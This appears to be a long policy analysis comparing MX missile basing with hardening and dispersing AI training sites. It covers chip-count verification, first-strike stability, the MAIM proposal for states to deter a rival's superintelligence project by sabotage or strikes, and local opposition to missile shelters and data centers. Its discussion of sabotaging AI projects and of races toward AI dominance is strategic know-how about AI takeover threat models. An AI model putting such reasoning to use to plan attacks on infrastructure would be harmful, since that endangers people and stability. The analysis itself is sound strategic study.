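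A public list of sites would also be a list of targets. The parties to START I accepted this risk, and the US State Department's *Notification Protocol* required the coordinates of declared facilities, including silos. For smaller AI sites, a treaty could follow the MX plan and disclose how many chips are in a region but not exactly where they are, which a location check accurate to 500 kilometers would allow. A developer could also show inspectors the records of a training run after moving the run to another site, much as START I let a country report an exercise up to 18 hours after it began.

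Chips are still harder to count than missiles because they are smaller, far more numerous and useful for many things. A deployed SS-25 weighed 45 metric tons and served only to carry a nuclear warhead. The same AI chip can train a model, answer customers' questions or run a scientific simulation, and its owner may have legitimate reasons to keep its use secret. Limits on data flow could make these uses easier to tell apart, as the visible differences did for aircraft. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips whose outside connection is fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for conventional training. Low-communication training, which passes much less data between groups, could weaken that distinction.

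A count of missiles also stays useful longer than a count of chips. Russia's SS-25s carried the same single warhead for decades. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later, so a treaty that ignored clusters of 5,000 chips would soon allow runs it was meant to ban.

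## Whether protected sites calm a rival or provoke it

Protecting missiles is supposed to make their owner safer and reassure its enemy. Strategists call the result first-strike stability, meaning that neither side gains by attacking first in a crisis. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) think protecting AI training sites could instead provoke a rival and make the owner less safe.

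### Why surviving missiles discourage an attack

Suppose two countries each have 100 ten-warhead missiles in silos. If one attacks, aiming two warheads at each silo with the 72% chance of success used earlier, it uses 200 warheads and destroys 72 missiles. It has 800 warheads left and its victim has 280, so each country would much rather fire first than second. If each country instead has 1,000 single-warhead missiles, an attacker that fires all of them at 500 silos destroys 360 missiles and has no warheads left, while its victim has 640.

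Fear of attack can start a war that neither side wants. Let S be the loss a country would suffer if its enemy struck first, F its loss if it struck first itself, and p the probability its leader assigns to an imminent enemy attack. The expected loss is pS from waiting and F from attacking, so attacking looks better when p is greater than F/S. If striking first would halve the country's losses, the leader would attack once an enemy strike seemed more likely than not. If the enemy's surviving missiles could do nearly as much damage as an enemy first strike, the leader would have to be almost certain that a strike was coming before attacking.

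The MX complicated this argument because it could also destroy silos. Public estimates gave its warheads a yield of about 300 kilotons and a CEP of about 100 meters. By the formulas used earlier, a working warhead would have had about a 90% chance of destroying even a 5,000-psi silo. The 200 missiles President Carter planned would have carried 2,000 warheads, more than enough to aim one at each of about 1,400 Soviet silos. Hiding the missiles would have given the Soviet Union less to gain from striking first, but the United States more.

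American submarine missiles of 1980 raised this problem much less, because they were hard to find and not accurate enough to destroy most silos. Putting the MX in silos, as Reagan eventually did, gave Soviet leaders a reason to attack it and an American president a reason to launch it before they attacked.

### When dispersal looks like an attack

Aircraft taking off to escape an attack can look like they are preparing one. The Office of Technology Assessment warned of this problem with aircraft carrying MX missiles, and bombers had already posed it. During the Cuban missile crisis, Strategic Air Command sent nearly 200 medium bombers to about 30 civilian and military airfields. This protected the bombers, but a country planning to attack would also have dispersed its bombers first.

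Truck-mounted missiles leaving their garages would have been just as ambiguous. Under START I's exception for crisis dispersals, the other side would have stopped receiving notices just when it was most nervous. Submarines had an advantage because some were at sea every day, so an observer learned nothing new from an ordinary patrol.

A developer that sends a checkpoint to another site every hour is in a similar position, since it does nothing unusual in a crisis. But if it suddenly moves its largest training run, closes the site to visitors and stops publishing research, a rival could conclude that it is close to a breakthrough and wants to finish before anyone can interfere. The developer may only be worried about sabotage.

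### Why MAIM needs exposed sites

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, could dominate every other state, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They describe responses escalating from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centers, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI.

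The threat works only if the projects stay vulnerable, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reach understandings not to fortify them. They compare this with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses. A country with an effective defense might have thought it could strike first and stop the weakened retaliation, so both agreed to stay vulnerable.

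They also advise building large data centers in remote places, borrowing the Cold War idea of "city avoidance," which meant aiming at military targets and sparing cities. An attack on an isolated campus would kill fewer people and be less likely to grow into a wider war. Neither Colossus 2 in Memphis nor Stargate UAE, which has an air base nearby, fits this advice.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state fortified its project and refused to negotiate even after limited sabotage, this would confirm to rivals that its intentions were belligerent. Supporters of MAIM object to hardening that other states could see as a drastic escalation, but not to every kind of protection.

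Dispersal can send the same signal. A commenter defending MAIM in response to Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* listed hardening and dispersing computing among the attractive ways to subvert MAIM. The commenter suggested that states wanting stability might agree to keep their computing centralized even if technology no longer required it, and that a state could threaten to sabotage a large underground data center during construction.

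### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Most of MAIM's critics accept that states may want to sabotage a rival's AI project, but they doubt that the threat of sabotage would produce a stable peace.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of them: an obvious line that triggers a response, a clear view of what the rival is doing, reliable knowledge of who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether a country could still respond after an AI attack, whether its response would succeed, and whether anyone could lose control of the technology.

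The lack of a clear line may be the most serious gap, because a nuclear launch is a single event, while a company hands its research over to AI systems gradually. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Iskander Rehman recalls that the United States detected the first Soviet nuclear test when paper filters on weather aircraft picked up radioactive particles, and that some senior officials still refused to believe the result. He expects no comparable evidence when someone first builds a superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also emphasizes how hard it would be to track a rival's progress reliably.

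Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work with a vague line. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human involvement, gives MAIM a line too. They expect the recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

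The cyberattack example helps them less than it seems to. If hackers shut down the American power grid, everyone would know, and only the response would be uncertain. But a rival may not know whether research has been automated. Vague threats can still make a government cautious, but they can also lead a rival to attack a project that was never going to cross the line.

David Abecassis raises a related problem in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). MAIM's supporters want states to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but a state needs something like an inspection to know when to carry out the threat. He would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers, which outsiders can see more easily. A state could then get around the line by spreading its chips over many small sites.

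Abecassis also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects but never halted them. If delay is not enough to deter a government that thinks its survival is at stake, the threat has to include targets unrelated to AI, which is much more dangerous.

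Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He made this argument earlier with Rehman and Karl Mueller, his colleagues at RAND. They also argued that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its program, because it would lose the program whether it stopped or was sabotaged.

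The number of targets depends on what the attacker wants to stop. Half of the IT power that Epoch AI tracks is at no more than 34 sites. Stopping one company's largest training run might take one or two successful attacks, and could delay a developer with no reserve campus by about a year. Stopping a whole country's AI industry would take far more. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, since the threat could push a government toward less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. This is a weaker claim than saying that no state would dare to try.

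A threat to bomb a rival's campus is less believable than a threat to hack it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear strategy left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, and a missile strike would be even more provocative. According to Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, China seems to have no long-range missile that Americans would know was not nuclear if China fired it at the United States. An American president would therefore face the same few minutes of uncertainty that worried OTA about launch under attack.

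Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it will slow AI development by at least six months. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then act, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The combined estimate is lower than any of these because all three steps would have to happen. These are one analyst's guesses, and he treats them as largely independent even though China would be less likely to act if it expected the United States to fight back.

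### Proposals for resilience

Mazarr would let both countries protect their AI industries. His plan, "Resilient Equilibrium," combines promises not to attack each other's AI progress, better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing, hardening and actively defending AI infrastructure. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which relied on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike.

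The missile treaty supports his argument. It originally let each side defend two sites, one of which could be a missile field, and it never stopped either country from hardening silos or hiding submarines. Both countries left their cities exposed so that the other side could still retaliate, but they protected their own retaliatory weapons. MAIM would instead leave exposed the AI projects that each side fears.

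Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but do not think it matters. They describe MAIM as preemption and say its closest parallel is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program. In their view, the comparison with mutual assured destruction was meant to explain the idea, so its imperfections do not refute the argument.

Other proposals also rely on resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it. Mutual AI Redundant Safeguards (MARS) borrows from computer security, where defenders often settle for making an attack cost more than it is worth. It would spread important computing widely enough that no strike could be decisive. At the prices estimated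 earlier, drones would usually cost far less than the extra sites, so redundancy would have to deter by limiting the attacker's gains.

Mazarr's plan has an internal conflict, because each side is supposed to learn as much as possible about the other's AI while hiding parts of its own. It also depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, though he concedes that a single clear threshold could change everything. If one country could pull far ahead within months, making its project safe from attack would remove the only quick way to stop it.

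### A missile force and a development program

The disagreement depends on what survives an attack. Protecting missiles discourages attack because a country can retaliate with those that survive, but it cannot retaliate with a data center in the same way. If someone bombed an American training campus, the United States would retaliate with submarines, bombers and conventional forces, and losing the campus would not weaken them. AI could help a country retaliate in other ways, such as by running its cyber operations, but this would require copies of finished models on modest clusters, not a gigawatt site.

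A training site also becomes more threatening with time, because it may produce a much more capable model every few months, whereas a missile in a silo can do no more next year than it can today. A rival that fears the eventual result has a reason to act early, and protecting the site strengthens that reason because the rival can expect acting later to be harder.

Nuclear weapons programs are a closer match. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then secretly worked on enriching uranium at several sites. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain. When American, British and French leaders revealed the plant in 2009, President Obama said that its size and layout did not fit a peaceful program. The mountain put the plant beyond the reach of Israel's bombs, but the United States had a 30,000-pound bomb for such targets and attacked the plant in June 2025. Burying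 the plant had increased suspicion and left fewer countries able to attack it, but it did not prevent an attack.

A simple calculation combines these effects. Let q be the chance, in the rival's judgment, that a project will give its owner dominance, and s the chance that sabotage would stop it. If L is the rival's loss from being dominated and C is the cost of sabotage, including the risk of war, then sabotage looks worthwhile when q × s is greater than C/L. Suppose C is a tenth of L, so that the rival acts when q × s exceeds 10%. The other numbers below are also only illustrations:

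| Situation | Suspicion (q) | Chance that sabotage works (s) | q × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected site | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Protected site, no added suspicion | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Protected site, suspicion doubles | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Secret, fortified site in a race | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| The same site, still under construction | 40% | 80% | 32% |

Protection calms the rival if it lowers the chance of successful sabotage by a larger factor than it raises the rival's suspicion. Construction is the most dangerous period, because the rival can already see what the site will become and can still stop it. This period would be long for an underground campus, which could take years to dig.

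Remote siting also has a drawback in this calculation. If moving a campus away from a city halves C, the rival acts when q × s exceeds 5%, and even the unprotected site becomes worth attacking. MAIM's supporters can accept this because they want the threat to be believable. Someone who thinks most training runs are harmless would see it as making mistaken attacks more likely.

### Different attackers, different signals

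Protection against a smaller country's drones should provoke almost nobody. Iran's attacks on Gulf data centers were part of a war and had little to do with fear of superintelligence. Steel mesh, jammers, short-range interceptors and spare transformers would have made those attacks less effective, but they would not stop a great power determined to destroy a campus, so they leave MAIM's threat between great powers nearly intact.

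The UAE's possible move into the mountains is less clear-cut. A shelter deep enough to stop Iranian missiles would also make an attack by anyone else harder, and China might see a buried cluster full of American chips as part of the American effort. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) suggests asking which kinds of work belong in which countries, and under what conditions. If other powers could tell how a host was using its buried halls, they would have less to fear from one that served customers there than from one that trained the largest models.

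Between great powers in ordinary times, hacking, theft and hard-to-trace sabotage are more likely than missile strikes. Off-site checkpoints, separate fiber routes and spare parts are unlikely to alarm many rivals, because companies need them anyway for fires and equipment failures. Dispersal can also have an innocent explanation, such as the shortage of power and space that led Microsoft to link two campuses. A developer would find it harder to give a commercial reason for building a gigawatt data center under a mountain.

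Rehman sees a further weakness in private companies running the American sites. He suggests the government might publicly declare some laboratories off limits. This would deter attacks without hardening anything, but rivals would also learn which laboratories mattered most.

A developer can choose a wall that stops drones but not heavy bombs far more easily than it can leave a computer network open to only one foreign government. Delaney says that a supporter of MAIM might avoid the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can see into each other's projects and have an option short of bombing them. But criminals and smaller states could use some of the same openings, and a stolen model might spread to many groups.

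The signal a protected site sends matters most during a race to automate AI research. Suspicion would already be high, so even sensible precautions could look like the last step before a bid for dominance. Openness about the site would help. Delaney mentions that a country could also try to reassure rivals by writing into its AI models' rules that they must not help overthrow foreign governments, but he doubts that such promises would bind a country that had already become dominant. Inspectors could show that nobody was breaking an agreement, but if they found a violation at a site that no one could disable, the other side would have lost its quickest way to enforce the agreement.

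The timing of protection would therefore matter as well as its strength. Rivals would already see spare power equipment and off-site copies as normal if a company had put them in place years earlier. If the same equipment arrived at one campus in the month its owner handed research over to AI systems, it could look like preparation for a breakout.

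## Local opposition to missile fields and data centers

Local residents, as well as rival governments, can object to a protected site, and a dispersed system affects far more of them than a single base. President Carter's plan to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah had the approval of the Defense Department and Congress, but it faced opposition from ranchers, Native Americans, environmental groups and finally the region's largest church. AI developers have met growing resistance since 2025, mostly over electricity and water.

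### What the shelters would have taken

OTA estimated that the shelters and about 8,000 miles of road would spread over 12,000 to 15,000 square miles of desert valleys, nearly all of it federal land where ranchers grazed cattle and sheep under permits. The Air Force planned to fence off less than 35 square miles. Critics used a much larger figure. An American Historical Association article (2022) cites one economist's estimate that the plan would close 25,000 square miles to the public, more than OTA's entire deployment area. That figure is more plausible as an estimate of the region the project would have affected than of the land it would have fenced off.

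Ranchers still had good reason to worry. Construction would have stripped about 200 square miles, and the Air Force conceded that disturbed desert might need a century or more to recover. In the meantime, halogeton, a weed that can poison livestock, tends to replace the native plants. OTA calculated that if the damage spread a quarter of a mile from every road and shelter, it would cover about 5,000 square miles, including 4,000 along the roads (8,000 miles of road times a half-mile strip). If it spread half a mile, the total could reach 10,000. These were possible outcomes rather than forecasts, but the Air Force's own environmental study had used the half-mile distance as a rough guide.

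Irrigation could have helped the plants grow back, but OTA estimated that irrigating 5,000 square miles would take more than 3 million acre-feet of water a year, over three times all the water rights in the area. (An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons.) Building and running the missile system would have taken much less, peaking at 45,000 acre-feet a year. OTA thought enough water existed for that, though pumping it might have lowered water tables and dried up springs.

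Congress had asked the Air Force to use the least productive suitable land, but this was not clearly the cheapest choice. At OTA's prices, losing 200 square miles of cropland worth $80 an acre a year would cost about $10 million annually, while losing 5,000 square miles of desert range worth $5 an acre a year would cost $16 million.

The influx of workers would have changed the region as much as the construction itself. The Air Force expected about 17,000 construction workers at the peak and slightly more than 100,000 newcomers in all. OTA thought the project might need more than 40,000 workers, because six coal-fired power plants had needed on average 73% more workers than planned. The number of newcomers could then exceed 300,000. According to Bradley's *The MX Missile Project*, residents of Beaver County, Utah, were weighing estimates of 12,000 to 105,000 workers. Towns cannot plan schools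 and sewers around such uncertain numbers. OTA estimated that coping with the growth could cost up to $7 billion.

### Supporters and opponents

Supporters of the MX missile plan, at first including Nevada senator Howard Cannon, pointed to the jobs and money it would bring. The security force of 2,300 was to be a quarter of the permanent staff, which implies about 9,200 lasting jobs. OTA expected most of the better jobs to go to skilled newcomers, with few for unemployed residents and almost none for Native Americans. In January 1980, Deseret News found people around Delta, Utah, divided and often confused about the project.

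The Western Shoshone objected that they had never ceded their land to the United States and that the 1863 Treaty of Ruby Valley still protected it. In October 1979 the Western Shoshone Sacred Lands Association sued to stop the project. Many white ranchers belonged to the Sagebrush Rebellion, a movement that wanted the federal government to give up control of western land, and they saw the shelters as another federal land grab.

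The Great Basin MX Alliance included environmentalists, miners, academics and state officials, and High Country News describes it as a model that activists still follow. Joe Griggs, an organizer, said the opposition would never have formed without defense experts who could argue that the MX plan made the country less safe, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Diverse group closes ranks to oppose MX deployment*. Voters in several Nevada counties rejected the plan in advisory ballots in November 1980. Cattlemen and wool growers also filed a suit in August 1981, according to EBSCO.

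Residents also objected to becoming a target, which was the purpose of the shelters. Utah Humanities' *Citizen Activists Derail MX Missile System* quotes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff telling them, "We're sorry that someone has to be the bull's-eye, but you're it!" OTA estimated that fallout from an attack on the shelters alone could kill from under 5 million to more than 20 million people, depending on the wind. If the Soviet Union also attacked the existing missile fields and bomber bases, the attack on the shelters would probably add 1 million to 5 million deaths.

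Republican senators Paul Laxalt of Nevada and Jake Garn of Utah supported the MX missile but disliked the plan for basing it in their states. At the hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *MX Missile Basing Mode* (1980), Laxalt said that Nevada would host about 70% of the system and that its construction workers would form the state's third-largest city. He asked for a basing mode that would disrupt local life less, for money to reduce the effects, and for part of the system to go elsewhere.

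### The split plan and the environmental review

The Air Force had begun with seven suitable areas in ten states. In March 1980 it proposed ruling out land within 200 nautical miles of a coast, a border or another major target. According to GAO, only two areas passed, one in Nevada and Utah and the other in Texas and New Mexico. Putting half the system in each would have met Laxalt's request, but the Defense Department estimated that this would add more than $3 billion to the cost. Most of the land in Texas and New Mexico was also private and more densely settled, so the Air Force would have had to buy land or rights from many owners and conceal the missiles from more people living nearby.

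Federal law required an environmental impact statement, a published study of a project's effects, before the Air Force could choose a site. The final version slipped from September 1980 to May 1981, partly because the Air Force had to study the split plan and had redesigned the shelters. The choice of a deployment area moved from October 1980 to June 1981.

That eight-month delay may have mattered more than any protest. Carter's administration had planned to choose the site just before the November election, but the delay left the decision to Ronald Reagan, who had criticized the shelters during the campaign.

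### The church's statement

On May 5, 1981, the First Presidency, the highest governing body of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, publicly opposed the plan. About two-thirds of Utah's people belonged to the church. Its leaders condemned the arms race and warned that putting so many missiles in one place might invite a first strike. They also objected that one part of the population would bear "a highly disproportionate share of the burden" (quoted in Time's *Mormon leaders protest*). They asked the government to find another way to defend the country. According to Barnes's *My Dad Moved the Mormon Church on Nukes*, a Utah attorney had quietly lobbied them beforehand.

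Accounts differ on how much the church's statement changed opinion. FAIR's *What was the MX Missile System?* says that support for the missile among church members had been very high until then, while Time reported that opposition was already broad in both states. The lawsuits and the alliance came before the statement, so the church did not start the opposition, but it gave conservative politicians a respectable reason to join. Utah's governor, Scott Matheson, said the statement made it less likely that the shelters would be built, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mormon opposition raises more doubt on MX siting*.

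### Why Reagan dropped the shelters

When Reagan cancelled the shelter plan on October 2, 1981, a reporter asked him whether the church and his close friend Laxalt had decided the matter. He denied it (Reagan Library, 1981). He said he cancelled the plan because the Soviet Union could add missiles faster than the United States could add shelters, and just as cheaply.

Some evidence supports him. The Townes panel had also objected to shelters on economic grounds, and a smaller plan with 1,000 shelters was still the leading option four months after the church's statement.

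But the strategic explanation is incomplete. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimates had favored shelters over warheads, at least if a treaty limited Soviet forces. Reagan also said that missiles in shelters would be as vulnerable as those in silos, and then put the MX in silos. If neither base was safe, one clear advantage of the silos was that nobody had to give up land for them.

The timing also suggests that the senators had some influence. Reagan's announcement came about two weeks after what the American Historical Association calls a reportedly bitter meeting with Laxalt and Garn, and it ruled out the 1,000-shelter plan by name. Reagan already doubted the plan, so opposition was probably not the only reason he rejected it, but it made the plan very damaging for him politically because many of the people who hated it had voted for him. The Salt Lake Tribune (2021) writes that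 the church "helped shoot down" the plan, which is about right.

### Data centers in 2025 and 2026

No government agency counts how many data centers local opposition has stopped, so the usual figures come from private trackers. Data Center Watch, run by the AI security company 10a Labs, searches news reports, public records and local groups' announcements. It counted $64 billion in American projects that opponents helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, including $18 billion that were blocked. It counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed in the following three months. These totals exaggerate what opponents have stopped because they use developers' announced costs and include the full cost of a large campus even if it was only briefly delayed.

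Heatmap Pro, the data service of the climate news site Heatmap, found that at least 25 data center projects were cancelled after local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024. Some of these projects may also have had other problems. The count draws on press reports, public records and company announcements. Opponents were contesting 99 of the 770 planned data centers that Heatmap Pro tracked.

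The outcomes of individual disputes have varied:

| Place | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tucson, Arizona | The city council unanimously rejected "Project Blue" in August 2025, and the developer pursued it outside the city |
| Indianapolis, Indiana | Google withdrew its proposal in September 2025, shortly before a council vote |
| Caledonia, Wisconsin | Microsoft dropped its proposed site in October 2025 after residents objected |
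| St. Charles, Missouri | The city adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | The township refused to rezone farmland, the developer sued, and the township settled and let the project proceed |

The largest dispute in the old MX states is in Box Elder County, Utah, where backers including the investor Kevin O'Leary have proposed a campus of about 40,000 acres (62 square miles). It could eventually draw nine gigawatts, roughly seven times as much as Colossus 2. County commissioners approved it in May 2026 despite large protests over its water use and its effect on the Great Salt Lake. The site covers nearly twice as much land as the Air Force planned to fence for the MX.

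Opinion polls suggest that developers will meet more resistance. In a 2025 Heatmap poll, 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby. In March 2026, Gallup found that about seven in ten opposed building AI data centers in their area. Gallup asked specifically about AI data centers, so the two results do not show exactly how far opinion moved.

In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that serve cloud and AI companies. According to Sofi (2026), in *The Political Constraint on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout*, her order said the pause would protect residents from paying for power lines built for customers who might never arrive.

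### Different burdens, different rewards

The complaints about shelters and data centers overlap, but their weight differs:

| | MX shelters | Large data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Roads and shelters across thousands of square miles | Usually one compact site, often on farmland |
| Water | 45,000 acre-feet a year at the peak | Up to about 5,600 acre-feet a year for a site using five million gallons a day |
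| Electricity | New supply needed, but a modest amount | The main cost dispute, because a campus may need as much as a city |
| Noise | Mostly from construction and patrols | Constant, from fans and sometimes gas turbines |
| Newcomers | 100,000 to more than 300,000 | Up to several thousand builders, then a small staff |
| Danger | Millions of possible deaths from fallout | A risk mainly to people on the site or close to it |
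| Main reward | Construction wages and about 9,200 permanent jobs | Construction wages and local taxes |

The MX would have used about as much water in its peak year as eight of the heaviest-using data centers, but over a much larger area. Electricity is different because people can pay for a data center without living near one. PJM, which runs the power grid for more than 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia, pays power plants up to three years in advance to be available. Its independent market monitor estimated that existing and planned data centers accounted for $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the auction for 2027–2028. The data centers' share is about $97 per person in the region if split equally. Of that share, $6.2 billion came from data centers that PJM expected but that were not yet running.

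Sofi cautions that the estimate holds the supply of power nearly fixed, so it does not prove that data centers alone raised the price. The auction's minimum price also limited the modeled saving. In March 2026 the largest technology companies signed a White House pledge to pay the full cost of the power and equipment they need. Sofi points out that federal regulators oversee wholesale power while states largely set household rates, so no single authority can ensure that customers' bills reflect the pledge.

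Data center owners can offer local governments property tax revenue, which the Air Force could not because federal property is exempt from local property tax. One couple in Pioche, Nevada, complained to their governor that the missile range would take farmland off the tax rolls. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year in taxes from them. The revenue is smaller where officials grant tax breaks to attract a project, and neighboring counties receive none of it even though they also face higher power prices.

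Few opponents of American data centers have argued that the sites could become targets, although the 2026 strikes made that danger real in other countries. Residents could start to raise it if governments began treating training sites as strategic, especially if a company spread its sites so that an enemy would have to attack all of them. Each town would then take on a small share of the role that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs gave to Nevada and Utah.

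### Ten sites and ten decisions

A developer that builds ten sites instead of one campus needs ten communities to agree. If each has an 80% chance of agreeing and the decisions are independent, the chance that all ten agree is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. For the 16 sites priced earlier, it is under 3%. To have a 90% chance of getting all ten, the developer would need a 99% chance at each one.

The chance of success at each site may be higher than 80%, judging by recent projects. Heatmap Pro found that about 40% of projects facing sustained opposition end in cancellation. If that rate applied to the 99 contested projects among the 770, about 5% of the 770 would fail. A 95% chance of success at each site gives a 60% chance of securing all ten. But developers avoid places where they expect opposition, and a company that needed many more sites would run out of friendly ones.

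The calculation changes if one site can replace another. Suppose the developer still needs ten sites but applies for more, each with an 80% chance:

| Sites proposed | Chance that at least ten are approved |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 12 | 56% |
| 13 | 75% |
| 15 | 94% |

Five spare applications make success almost certain where failure would otherwise be likely to the same degree. AI sites are fairly easy to substitute because low-communication training lets distant sites work together, though each still needs power and fiber. The Air Force had almost no substitutes after its screening left two areas. It could have moved a few shelters to a neighboring valley, but to build the system it needed the support of either Nevada and Utah or Texas and New Mexico.

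A single state can also block several applications at once. If the 15 applications are spread evenly over three states and one imposes a moratorium like New York's, the developer loses five and needs approval for all of the remaining ten, so its chance of success falls back to 11%. Spreading applications over more states would reduce this risk.

Spare applications can also raise costs for other electricity customers. Developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project, and federal regulators have warned that these duplicates can inflate demand forecasts. A company that applied for 15 sites to build ten could add five sites to the forecasts that would never be built. If grid planners paid for power to serve them, household bills could rise, and opponents would have another argument for a moratorium. PJM now screens large requests for duplicates, and a 2025 Texas law requires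 large customers to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state.

Smaller sites may avoid some votes. Many towns allow data centers in industrial zones without special approval, and a 1.5-megawatt site could fit into an existing building. A 77-megawatt site would be harder to set up unnoticed. Dispersal therefore adds the most approvals for mid-sized sites, which would also work best together for training.

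### What the federal government can override

The federal government had unusually strong legal powers over the MX site because it owned almost all the land. But the Engle Act requires Congress to approve military withdrawals of more than 5,000 acres of public land, and the Air Force allowed ten months for a process that normally took about three years. Carter also promised to follow state water law, so the Air Force had to apply to Nevada and Utah for water, and both states held public hearings. OTA noted that Congress could authorize the government to take water rights from their owners, who could claim compensation, and that the Shoshone claim left the government's ownership of the land itself in doubt.

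Washington has less control over data centers, most of which stand on private land under local zoning rules. In April 2026 President Trump issued two determinations under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president support industries essential to defense, one covering equipment for the electric grid and the other large energy projects. Both rest on section 303, which lets the government make purchases, commit to future ones and fund new production. They can help a developer get transformers sooner, but they do not cancel a town's zoning decision or a state's moratorium, such as the pause New York announced less than three months later.

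The government can also offer its own land. In 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centers, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and the Air Force invited companies to lease land at several bases. Data centers on federal land avoid most local zoning votes but may still depend on nearby utilities and water systems.

Building on federal land to avoid local refusals has drawbacks for a developer who wants its computing to survive an attack. A military base is a clearer target than an industrial park. Federal land also has a limited number of places to build, so relying on it could concentrate the computing at a few well-known sites again.
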